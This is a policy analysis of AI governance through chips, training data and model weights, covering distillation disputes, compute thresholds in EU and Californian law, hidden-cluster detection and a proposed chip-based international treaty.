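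Because of rounding, the repeated training will rarely match the record exactly, and an inspector who tolerates small differences may miss some cheating. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) have the developer log close rounding decisions so that an inspector with a different chip can reproduce them. They got exact agreement across three types of Nvidia chip, but their largest model had only 117 million weights.

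In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a check that needs less computation. A model is usually a little better at predicting text it has just trained on, and the advantage fades as training continues. An inspector can look for this temporary improvement in each copy of the model saved during training. If the developer has listed text that it did not use, the improvement will be missing for that text. The check requires these saved copies, which outsiders testing a published model do not have.

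The checks would have to run on machines that both sides trust, so that the inspector couldn't copy all this material. Evidence about chips could require disclosing much less. The unused rows that identified DeepSeek-V4-Flash would fit in a few megabytes and are useless to a thief. A developer with a private model could give an inspector similar rows, along with invoices and chip serial numbers that would be harder to fake consistently.

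### What investigators can infer

An investigator can use published weights to contradict a developer. If a company claimed to have trained a model on Huawei chips, a bit-for-bit match with a B300 would give a regulator good reason to ask for its purchase records and cloud bills. If a model reproduced an entire novel, the developer could hardly deny having trained on the text. Neither finding would show how the developer got the chips or the book.

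The weights are much less useful for showing that a developer did not use particular chips or data. A chip's pattern may be missing because the developer used different software, and a model that cannot reproduce a book may still have been trained on it. Even perfect training records would show only how the developer made one model. An inspector would have to account for all of the developer's chips to find out whether it had secretly trained another.

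These methods also leave private models largely unexamined. Zhang et al. (2025), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, tried to identify the type of chip running a model, not the type that trained it. They were 84 to 100 per cent accurate when they had access to the model's internals, but at best three times as accurate as random guessing when they had only its answers. A developer that wants to hide how it made a model therefore has a new reason not to publish the weights.

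## Can a developer do without an input it is denied?

Control over chips, data or weights gives a government or company power over a developer only if the developer has no good substitute. A developer short of chips can improve its algorithms or buy chips made in its own country. If it lacks data or the money to train a model from scratch, it can train on the answers of another company's model or generate training text with its own.

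### Better algorithms instead of more chips

An algorithmic improvement lets a developer get the same result with fewer operations. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 896 groups of weights called experts but uses only 16 of them for each token, so most of its 2.8 trillion weights are unused at any given step. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (Li, 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that its design changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2, released a year earlier.

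That is the company's own figure, but it is close to the lowest of three general estimates. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale and estimated a gain of about 6 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) measured how little compute later models need to match an earlier one and estimated a gain of 16 to 60 times a year, depending on the method.

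These rates lead to very different answers for the run of 10²⁵ FLOP that takes about 3,250 H100s for 90 days:

| Gain each year | H100s needed after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1,083 | 120 |
| 6 times | 542 | 15 |
| 16 times | 203 | Less than 1 |
| 60 times | 54 | Less than 1 |

If the compute required fell 60-fold each year, then after three years a single H100 could do the whole job in about a day and a half. That is hard to believe, so the highest rates probably describe only the first year or so after a new capability appears. These rates also include gains from everything that helps a follower, such as better training data and distillation from a stronger model, so they would fall if followers lost access to stronger models.

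Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150, and the margins of error overlap. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation to train (about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 5.8 × 10²⁴ for K2.5), although it labels the GPT-5 figure "speculative".

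Even the slowest of these rates weakens any limit set as a number of chips. A data centre abroad can rent 757 H100s to Chinese tenants without a licence. Those chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but after two years of threefold annual gains in efficiency, they could produce the same result in about 14 months.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes from gains like these that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. Its main example is DeepSeek, which built a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals by using memory more efficiently and training on machine-generated data. But DeepSeek still used good American chips. DePue's forensic work matched DeepSeek-V3 to Nvidia's Hopper generation and the V4 models to Blackwell.

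Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues the opposite. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If everyone becomes three times as efficient, that ratio stays the same. A developer with few chips catches up only if its efficiency improves faster than the leaders', and there are several reasons to doubt that it will.

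Developers need chips to find better algorithms, because they have to test whether an idea works at a large scale. Experiments use most of AI companies' compute, including at MiniMax and Zhipu. Some improvements also save more compute in larger training runs, so the companies with the largest runs gain the most from them. Those companies can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

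Followers can copy ideas instead of discovering them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with limited information about it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, in some cases with several times less training compute. But a follower still has to work out which ideas matter and then train a new model, which might take three months. Meanwhile, the leaders keep improving, and they can also copy the followers, especially those that publish their work.

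A developer also needs chips to serve its users, even if it trained the model cheaply. Two days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers, saying that demand had nearly exhausted its computing capacity. Just holding K3 in memory at one byte per weight takes 35 H100s. Leading developers also increasingly use their own models for research. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total.

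I find Epoch AI's argument

 more convincing if a government wants to keep its lead over another country, because the leaders' own gains preserve the gap. But if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach, the leaders' progress is irrelevant. What matters is how few chips that capability requires, and the number keeps falling.

### Chinese chips instead of American ones

Huawei is the main alternative to Nvidia for Chinese developers. Blablová and Rahman (2025) report in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and aimed to make 400,000 Ascend 910 chips in 2025. By July 2026, its expected capacity for that year was 750,000 chips.

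That is fast growth, but many developers share the output. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in remarks leaked in July 2026 that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. His full request would have taken more than a quarter of Huawei's capacity for the year. He expected the shortage to last at least three years and called it "currently basically unsolvable". Liang had reason to blame a supplier when talking to investors, but his account fits Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

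DeepSeek could train a substantial model with even 16,000 chips. If each did half the work of an H100, they could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, which is above the EU's threshold. In the same time, 200,000 of these chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek can therefore still train models despite the shortage, but not at the largest scale.

Export controls on chipmaking equipment help explain the shortage. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of the chips made by Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, work, compared with 90 per cent of TSMC's chips of the same generation. Huawei's Ascend 910C also has a third of the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, and developers complain that its software is unstable and poorly documented. More than 90 per cent of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 in Epoch AI's data were trained on Western hardware.

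Huawei's chips can still relieve the shortage indirectly. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use them for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Inference on Huawei chips frees some Nvidia capacity for training, so a regulator who counted only the models trained on Huawei chips would underestimate the chips' value.

The new American limits on rented computing will test how far Huawei can fill the gap. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all its computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, may slip to early 2027 or later. Analysts quoted there think Huawei may partly make up for the loss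 by 2027. These forecasts rest largely on unnamed sources, and BIS may license some of the foreign data centres. But the companies would have little reason to expect such long delays if they could easily switch to Huawei.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation lets a developer benefit from another company's training without getting its weights. The developer sends questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and collects its answers, ideally with the reasoning written out. It then trains its own model, the "student", to predict those answers token by token, as it would with any other text. It can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and train the student to earn higher grades.

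Distillation needs little data. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. The hypothetical model with 100 billion weights was trained on 2,500 times as much text. If a limit on outgoing data made the theft of a terabyte of weights take almost ten days, 4 billion tokens could still get out in under four hours.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (somewhat easier problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four possible answers):

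| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student solves most of the MATH problems, but on GPQA it does little better than guessing, which would score 25 per cent. A small model can apparently learn how to work through problems more easily than it can acquire broad knowledge. The Qwen models could already do some mathematics, so the table does not show how much of each score came from R1.

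Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities by a factor of several, though probably not ten, and by more for a narrow skill. It would be surprised if a student model a hundredth of its teacher's size kept the same range of abilities. Students may also do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere. To reason well in many settings, a model usually needs reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, so the developer still has to build practice tasks and pay for that training.

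### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of the company's terms of service and its ban on access from China. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers mostly sought Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

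Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. If exchanges with Moonshot and DeepSeek were as long, Moonshot would have obtained about 26 billion tokens, more than six times the amount used to distil R1, and DeepSeek more than a billion.

Outsiders cannot check these counts, which come from Anthropic's private records. Anthropic competes with all three companies and uses the episode to argue for chip controls, saying that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. That is true for a frontier-sized student model but not for a small one. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 32 billion weights on 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which eight H100s could do in about three days. A small student's developer can also download a ready-made model to start from.

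The practice extends well beyond these companies. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents showing that firms and universities used American models to build training data. Distillation is not illegal, and Anthropic itself calls it a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models. When American officials raised distillation in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

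### The dispute over Kimi K3's origins

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. He also accused the company of building an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the day before that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*.

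Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, had already denied rumours that K3 was a distilled copy, and credited its new architecture. Another employee, Randy Xian, suggested that Moonshot had too little time to distil Fable, which became public on 1 July, before K3 launched on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes researchers who called the accusations "political" and "reckless". They objected that officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

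Xian's argument is good evidence that Fable did not supply most of K3's abilities, because Moonshot must have begun the main training long before July. It does not rule out a smaller contribution, because a developer can add a few billion tokens of another model's answers late in training, and Fable had also been available before 12 June, when Anthropic disabled it. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models too, as Anthropic alleged in February.

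The public evidence is limited on both sides. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. On its own, this is weak evidence that K3 was distilled from Claude.

A real watermark would be stronger evidence. A provider can make its model slightly favour certain words, and a student model trained on enough of its answers picks up the same preference. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) detected that preference in an open-weight student when only 5 per cent of its training text was watermarked, with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match. Bessent did not explain what kind of watermark he meant. If he had a result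 like this, publishing it could have settled much of the argument.

### How providers limit distillation

A single distillation request can look like any other customer's question. Anthropic says distillation can be recognized by patterns across requests, such as a huge number of similar prompts aimed at one valuable skill. It has built classifiers (programs that sort traffic into types) to detect these patterns, and other tools to detect coordinated accounts. It has also strengthened identity checks for some kinds of account. Since April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shared information about copying attempts through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

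Providers can also make their answers less useful for training. A model's written reasoning is especially valuable to a student model, so a provider can hide it or show only part of it. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic stopped users from altering the conversation history around Claude's reasoning in October 2026, and separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones. Such measures can also hinder honest customers, who may want the reasoning to check an answer.

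The surest protection against distillation is to keep the best model private or sell it only to selected customers, but the developer then gives up most of the revenue from that model. A company that sells answers to the public can slow distillation but probably cannot stop it, because answers worth buying are also useful for training another model.

Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution quoted by Lin, expects a crackdown on distillation to affect Chinese companies sooner than the limits on rented chips. Developers use other models' answers mostly in post-training, the shorter phase that refines an existing model, so losing them would slow the next update. The limits on chips would mainly delay the next flagship model, which needs a large new training run, so answers from Claude do not fully replace chips.

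### Machine-written text instead of human text

A developer can also have its own model write training data. This works best when a computer can check the result. For example, the model tries a programming problem many times, and the developer runs each program and trains only on those that pass the tests. The same method works for mathematics problems with known answers. The model can learn from its successful attempts even if most of them fail.

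Checking is much harder for ordinary prose. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on human text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. The text got worse with each generation, because each model lost some of the rarer material and added errors. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in every generation's training data, the decline was much smaller.

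Developers usually mix the two kinds of text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models on different mixtures. Large training runs reached the same accuracy at predicting text 5 to 10 times faster when a model had rephrased a third of the web pages than when all the pages were ordinary ones. Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text, and textbook-style passages written entirely by a model were notably worse in many subjects. So machine-written text reduced the amount of human text needed, but did not replace it.

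Microsoft's Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, shows a similar division between skills and facts. About 40 per cent of its training text was machine-generated. Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024) report in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* that Phi-4 beat its teacher model, GPT-4o, on GPQA and MATH. But on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Phi-4 scored 3 per cent and GPT-4o scored 39 per cent. Phi-4's small size and its training to decline uncertain questions explain part of that gap.

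A model can rearrange facts it has learned and sometimes work out new ones, but it cannot write a newspaper's next investigation or supply a company's customer records. Owners of new or private facts therefore keep their bargaining power. The owner of a website whose text is mainly useful for training a model to write clear sentences has much less, because a developer could use rephrased pages from elsewhere instead.

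Better training methods can also reduce the need for data. Huang, who has an obvious interest in saying so, claims that a new technique lets Moonshot get the results of 40 trillion tokens from 20 trillion, at a time when the world's usable training data is nearly exhausted.

### How long exclusion lasts

All these substitutes affect how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, or 8 points on its index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag at around three months.

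These figures may understate the lag, because developers can tune their models to do well on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a lag of four months would be closer to eight. But private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often use open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

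The lag is also somewhat longer in tests of hacking ability. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, while earlier open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

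A company that keeps a model's weights secret can therefore expect a model about as capable to be available for anyone to download within roughly four to eight months of its own model's release. Its lead may be longer if it uses the model internally before releasing it.

The lag also depends on whether developers publish their weights. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of keeping more of its models closed. If the others did the same, open-weight models would lag further even if Chinese developers were no further behind. Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

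A delay of a few months is valuable if defenders use it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received them. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each. Keeping a stronger model's weights secret does not stop attacks that a published model can already carry out, but Firefox's developers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

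## Which rules can be built on each input?

A government that regulates advanced AI may want to know who trains powerful models, limit who can train them, stop a trained model from spreading, pay the people whose work developers used, or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Chips are the most useful input for the first two aims. They help much less with the other three, which depend on weights or data.

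### Five aims

A government that wants to find out who trains powerful models can start with chips, because a developer has to buy or rent thousands of them before it begins. An inspector can compare the developer's reports with its purchase records, cloud bills and electricity use. It is harder to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But suppose that 100 out of 10,000 large computing jobs are AI training, and the classifier gets 5 per cent of each kind wrong. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others. These flags would help an inspector decide where to look first, but nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against operators who disguise their work.

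Limits on who can train also work best through chips, and they have to take effect before the training run ends, because a developer who loses the chips afterwards still has the model. Export licences and the American limit on rented computing both take effect early enough. An inspector would compare the chips in the building with a registry and check the operator's logs for customers who exceeded the limit.

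A government can stop model weights from spreading only until they leak or the developer publishes them. Rules on weights need to apply before release, as soon as training has produced useful weights, because a thief can take an unreleased model. An inspector would check who can access the file, how fast data can leave the building, and whether the developer watches for distillation. Rules on chips help indirectly, because a government that knows about a large training run also knows whose security to inspect.

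Payment rules depend on training data. A developer can buy a licence before it collects a work, or a court can award damages afterwards. In either case, the evidence is in download logs, receipts and contracts. A government could instead charge a levy that doesn't need this evidence. Many European countries charge makers of copying devices a fee and pass the money to authors and musicians, because nobody can trace each private copy. A similar charge on AI developers could be based on their revenue or training compute, which are easier to measure than the use of any one book. But someone would have to decide how to divide the money, and an author whose work improved a model a great deal might get no more than one whose work was not in its training data.

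A government can get a private model withdrawn quickly. Anthropic disabled two models for every customer in June 2026. An inspector could confirm such a withdrawal by trying to use the service, but it is harder to confirm that the developer has deleted its stored copies. For a published model, the government's remaining influence comes from the hardware needed to run it. Kimi K3 needs 35 H100s just to fit in memory, so most people have to use it through a cloud company. A government could order cloud companies and download sites within its reach to drop the model. This would reduce casual use, but it wouldn't stop a foreign host or anyone with enough chips of their own, and it would barely affect the use of a model that fits on a laptop.

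| Aim | Main input | Stage | What an inspector would check | What could escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know who trains powerful models | Chips | Before and during training | Purchases, cloud bills, electricity, reported FLOP | Small or scattered clusters |
| Limit who can train them | Chips | Before training ends | Registry against chips on site, tenants' allocations | Smuggled chips, chips from other suppliers |
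| Stop a model from spreading | Weights | From the first useful copy until publication | Access logs, traffic limits, encryption keys | Unrecorded copies, distillation |
| Pay the people whose work was used | Data | Before collection, or after training | Download logs, licences, receipts | Works that nobody can prove the developer used |
| Withdraw a dangerous model | Weights if private, chips if published | After release | Whether the service has stopped, what happened to stored copies | Every copy that someone has downloaded |

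### Why lawmakers count training operations

Rules for the first aim usually rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which extra legal duties apply. Lawmakers care more about what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. Tests of a finished model can also miss abilities, or give different results when the tester rewords a question.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) explains why training FLOP is an attractive substitute. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, so a developer that cuts computation to escape a rule will usually get a worse model. The count is also comparable across different chips, and the developer can estimate it in advance. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, the hypothetical model with 100 billion weights would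 reach 10²⁵ FLOP at about 16.7 trillion tokens, so its developer would know before training whether the extra duties applied. A regulator could later compare the reported figure with the chip-hours on the developer's cloud bills.

A compute threshold also separates large companies from small ones. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, more than most universities and start-ups can spend on one model.

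But a specialised model can be dangerous with far less computation. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a much lower one of 10²³ for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences such as DNA. Pistillo and colleagues point out that, under this wording, a developer could train a model on every known protein sequence and still avoid the lower threshold by adding enough other text. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

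Developers also do most of the counting themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to verify the figures developers report.

### What the European and Californian thresholds trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The total includes fine-tuning and any computation the developer used to generate training data. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

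The threshold creates only a presumption. A developer may argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission may designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

California's legislature first passed a bill, SB 1047, that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the computation also cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which also uses 10²⁶ and took effect in January 2026. A developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and it can be fined up to $1 million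 per violation.

Neither law requires permission to train a model. Both use the imprecise threshold only to decide which developers must explain their practices.

### Do the thresholds still catch the right models?

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the thresholds already miss some important recent models. Kimi K2.5 scores almost as high as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index but falls below both the European and Californian thresholds. GPT-5 is above the European threshold but below the Californian one, according to a more speculative estimate.

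Better algorithms will make such gaps more common. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that thresholds will have to fall, and that small, unmonitored clusters will eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. If a single consumer chip became enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. But other researchers, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ because the largest training runs keep growing.

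These recommendations conflict only if the same threshold has to serve two purposes. A regulator that wants to watch the few most advanced developers should raise the threshold as their training runs grow. One that wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability should lower it as training becomes more efficient. The second policy soon gives regulators many more developers to deal with. Pistillo and colleagues count two models above 10²³ FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by 2024.

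One proposed solution is to adjust the threshold for efficiency, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law might set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP "at 2023 efficiency", and the actual limit would fall each year as efficiency improved. But estimates of the rate vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of a factor of two to six each year, which would lower the limit to between 1.3 × 10²⁴ and 4.6 × 10²² FLOP after three years. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using broad capability tests instead, and lowering the threshold whenever a new model matches an older one with less computation. This is more practical, although a developer could make efficiency appear to improve faster than it had by tuning its model for the tests.

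Training thresholds also ignore the computation a model does while it runs. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer, or if it makes many attempts and a program picks the best. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model computes more for each answer. These numbers are illustrative, not experimental results, but they show how a developer could stay far below a threshold.

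The developer, or its customers, would then pay for the extra computation every time. Suppose each difficult task took an additional 10¹⁸ operations. After about 100 million tasks, the extra computation would equal the amount saved in training. A popular service could reach that number quickly, so its developer would have good reason to train a larger model. An attacker who needs only a few answers would never reach it, so the threshold offers little protection against such an attacker.

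Ansari still considers thresholds useful as a first screen, and Pistillo and colleagues treat them as a trigger for closer scrutiny. This is a good reply to the claim that thresholds are useless, but regulators need other tools for the models the screen misses, such as the Commission's power to designate smaller models. Regulators could also set thresholds lower to allow for later improvements, since Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that techniques applied after training can improve a model as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute.

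A regulator could also require the companies that run models to, for example, check customers' identities or monitor how people use a model. Ansari assessed 20 such mechanisms and found that 15 could use technology that companies already sell. None was adequate against a company that runs the model itself, has the resources of a state and wants to evade the rules.

### The comparison with uranium

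People who want international control of AI often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Much of their work is bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 1,050 left. If the inspectors measure 1,040, they ask the plant to explain the missing 10 kilograms.

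This works because uranium is a physical substance, and a plant can't send some away and still have it. Natural uranium is fairly common, but bomb-grade uranium is scarce because few plants can enrich it. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for a possible bomb, so inspectors know roughly how large a loss would matter. Reactors also use up uranium-235 by splitting it, which means it can't go into a weapon later, although they produce plutonium that inspectors have to track as well.

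The bookkeeping used for uranium also suits chips. A data centre that starts with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and ships 500 should have 11,500. Serial numbers allow an exact count, whereas measurements of uranium always have some error. A count of this kind raised suspicions about Megaspeed. Few companies can make advanced chips, just as few plants can enrich uranium.

Using a chip does not use it up. A chip that has run a chatbot all year can start training a prohibited model the next day, so inspectors have to monitor how chips are used as well as count them. The number of chips needed for a given AI capability also falls several-fold each year, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. Inspectors who know the location of every large cluster might therefore find within a few years that they need to count much smaller ones too.

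Inspectors cannot account for weights and data the way they account for uranium. A developer that sends a partner a copy of a model still has as many copies as before, so the inspector has nothing to subtract. Counting the keys to encrypted weights would come closer, but only if no unencrypted copy existed.

### A treaty built on chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) applies the nuclear model to chips in unusual detail. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, and believe that an AI much more capable than humans at all mental tasks could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would stop work towards such a system, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models.

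The treaty's limits depend on how much training someone wants to do. The last column shows how long the training would take on 16 H100s, using the proposal's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation.

| Training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
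| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions such as medicine | More than 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than 73 days |

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold. It would have covered DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models that existed by mid-2025. The separate limit on further training addresses open weights. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, but they think preventing large modifications is feasible.

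Anyone with a group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would spare nearly all private individuals but not a well-funded university laboratory. Each country would have 120 days to find these clusters and register their location, chip types and quantities, with serial numbers where available. It would update these records at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips, but might have to move a small cluster to a larger building and use it remotely.

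Inspectors would work in the declared facilities and could rerun some of the declared computations to check that the operator had described them truthfully. They would borrow methods from the IAEA, which has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

The plan relies on chips because frontier training needs thousands of them, their speeds can be measured, and an operator can switch them off. Their supply also depends on very few companies. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on these processors, and two or three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory. The treaty would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor.

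Rules on chips are weakest at finding small clusters that already exist. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 chips in one place would be easy to find and 10,000 would probably be fairly easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Two servers with a total of 16 H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary office building.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines eight sets of proposals, including this one, and reaches the same conclusion. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips from the factory and prevent violations in monitored buildings, if necessary by cutting the power. The search for hidden chips would fail first as the limit was lowered. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands or even millions had no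 known owner. A million would be enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16 chips. Koopmanschap also co-wrote the plan for a worldwide pause on dangerous training, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard hidden chips are to find.

Better algorithms would make hidden clusters more dangerous, so a treaty that controlled only chips would gradually stop working. If efficiency tripled each year, then after two years 16 H100s could do in 81 days what had taken them two years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that would make general AI models more capable, and to check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Even so, the ban depends on controlling people and ideas, which are much harder to count than chips.

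The United States and China would have to agree to the treaty first. They would form a council that decides by consensus, each would have a veto over the treaty's technical body, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve every training run above 10²² FLOP. Taiwan's cooperation would be essential because of TSMC. Its status makes membership awkward, so Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement similar to the one it already has with the IAEA and the United States, under which it accepts IAEA inspections. The Netherlands and South Korea, home to ASML and two of the main memory makers, would also have to take part, as would any country with large data centres.

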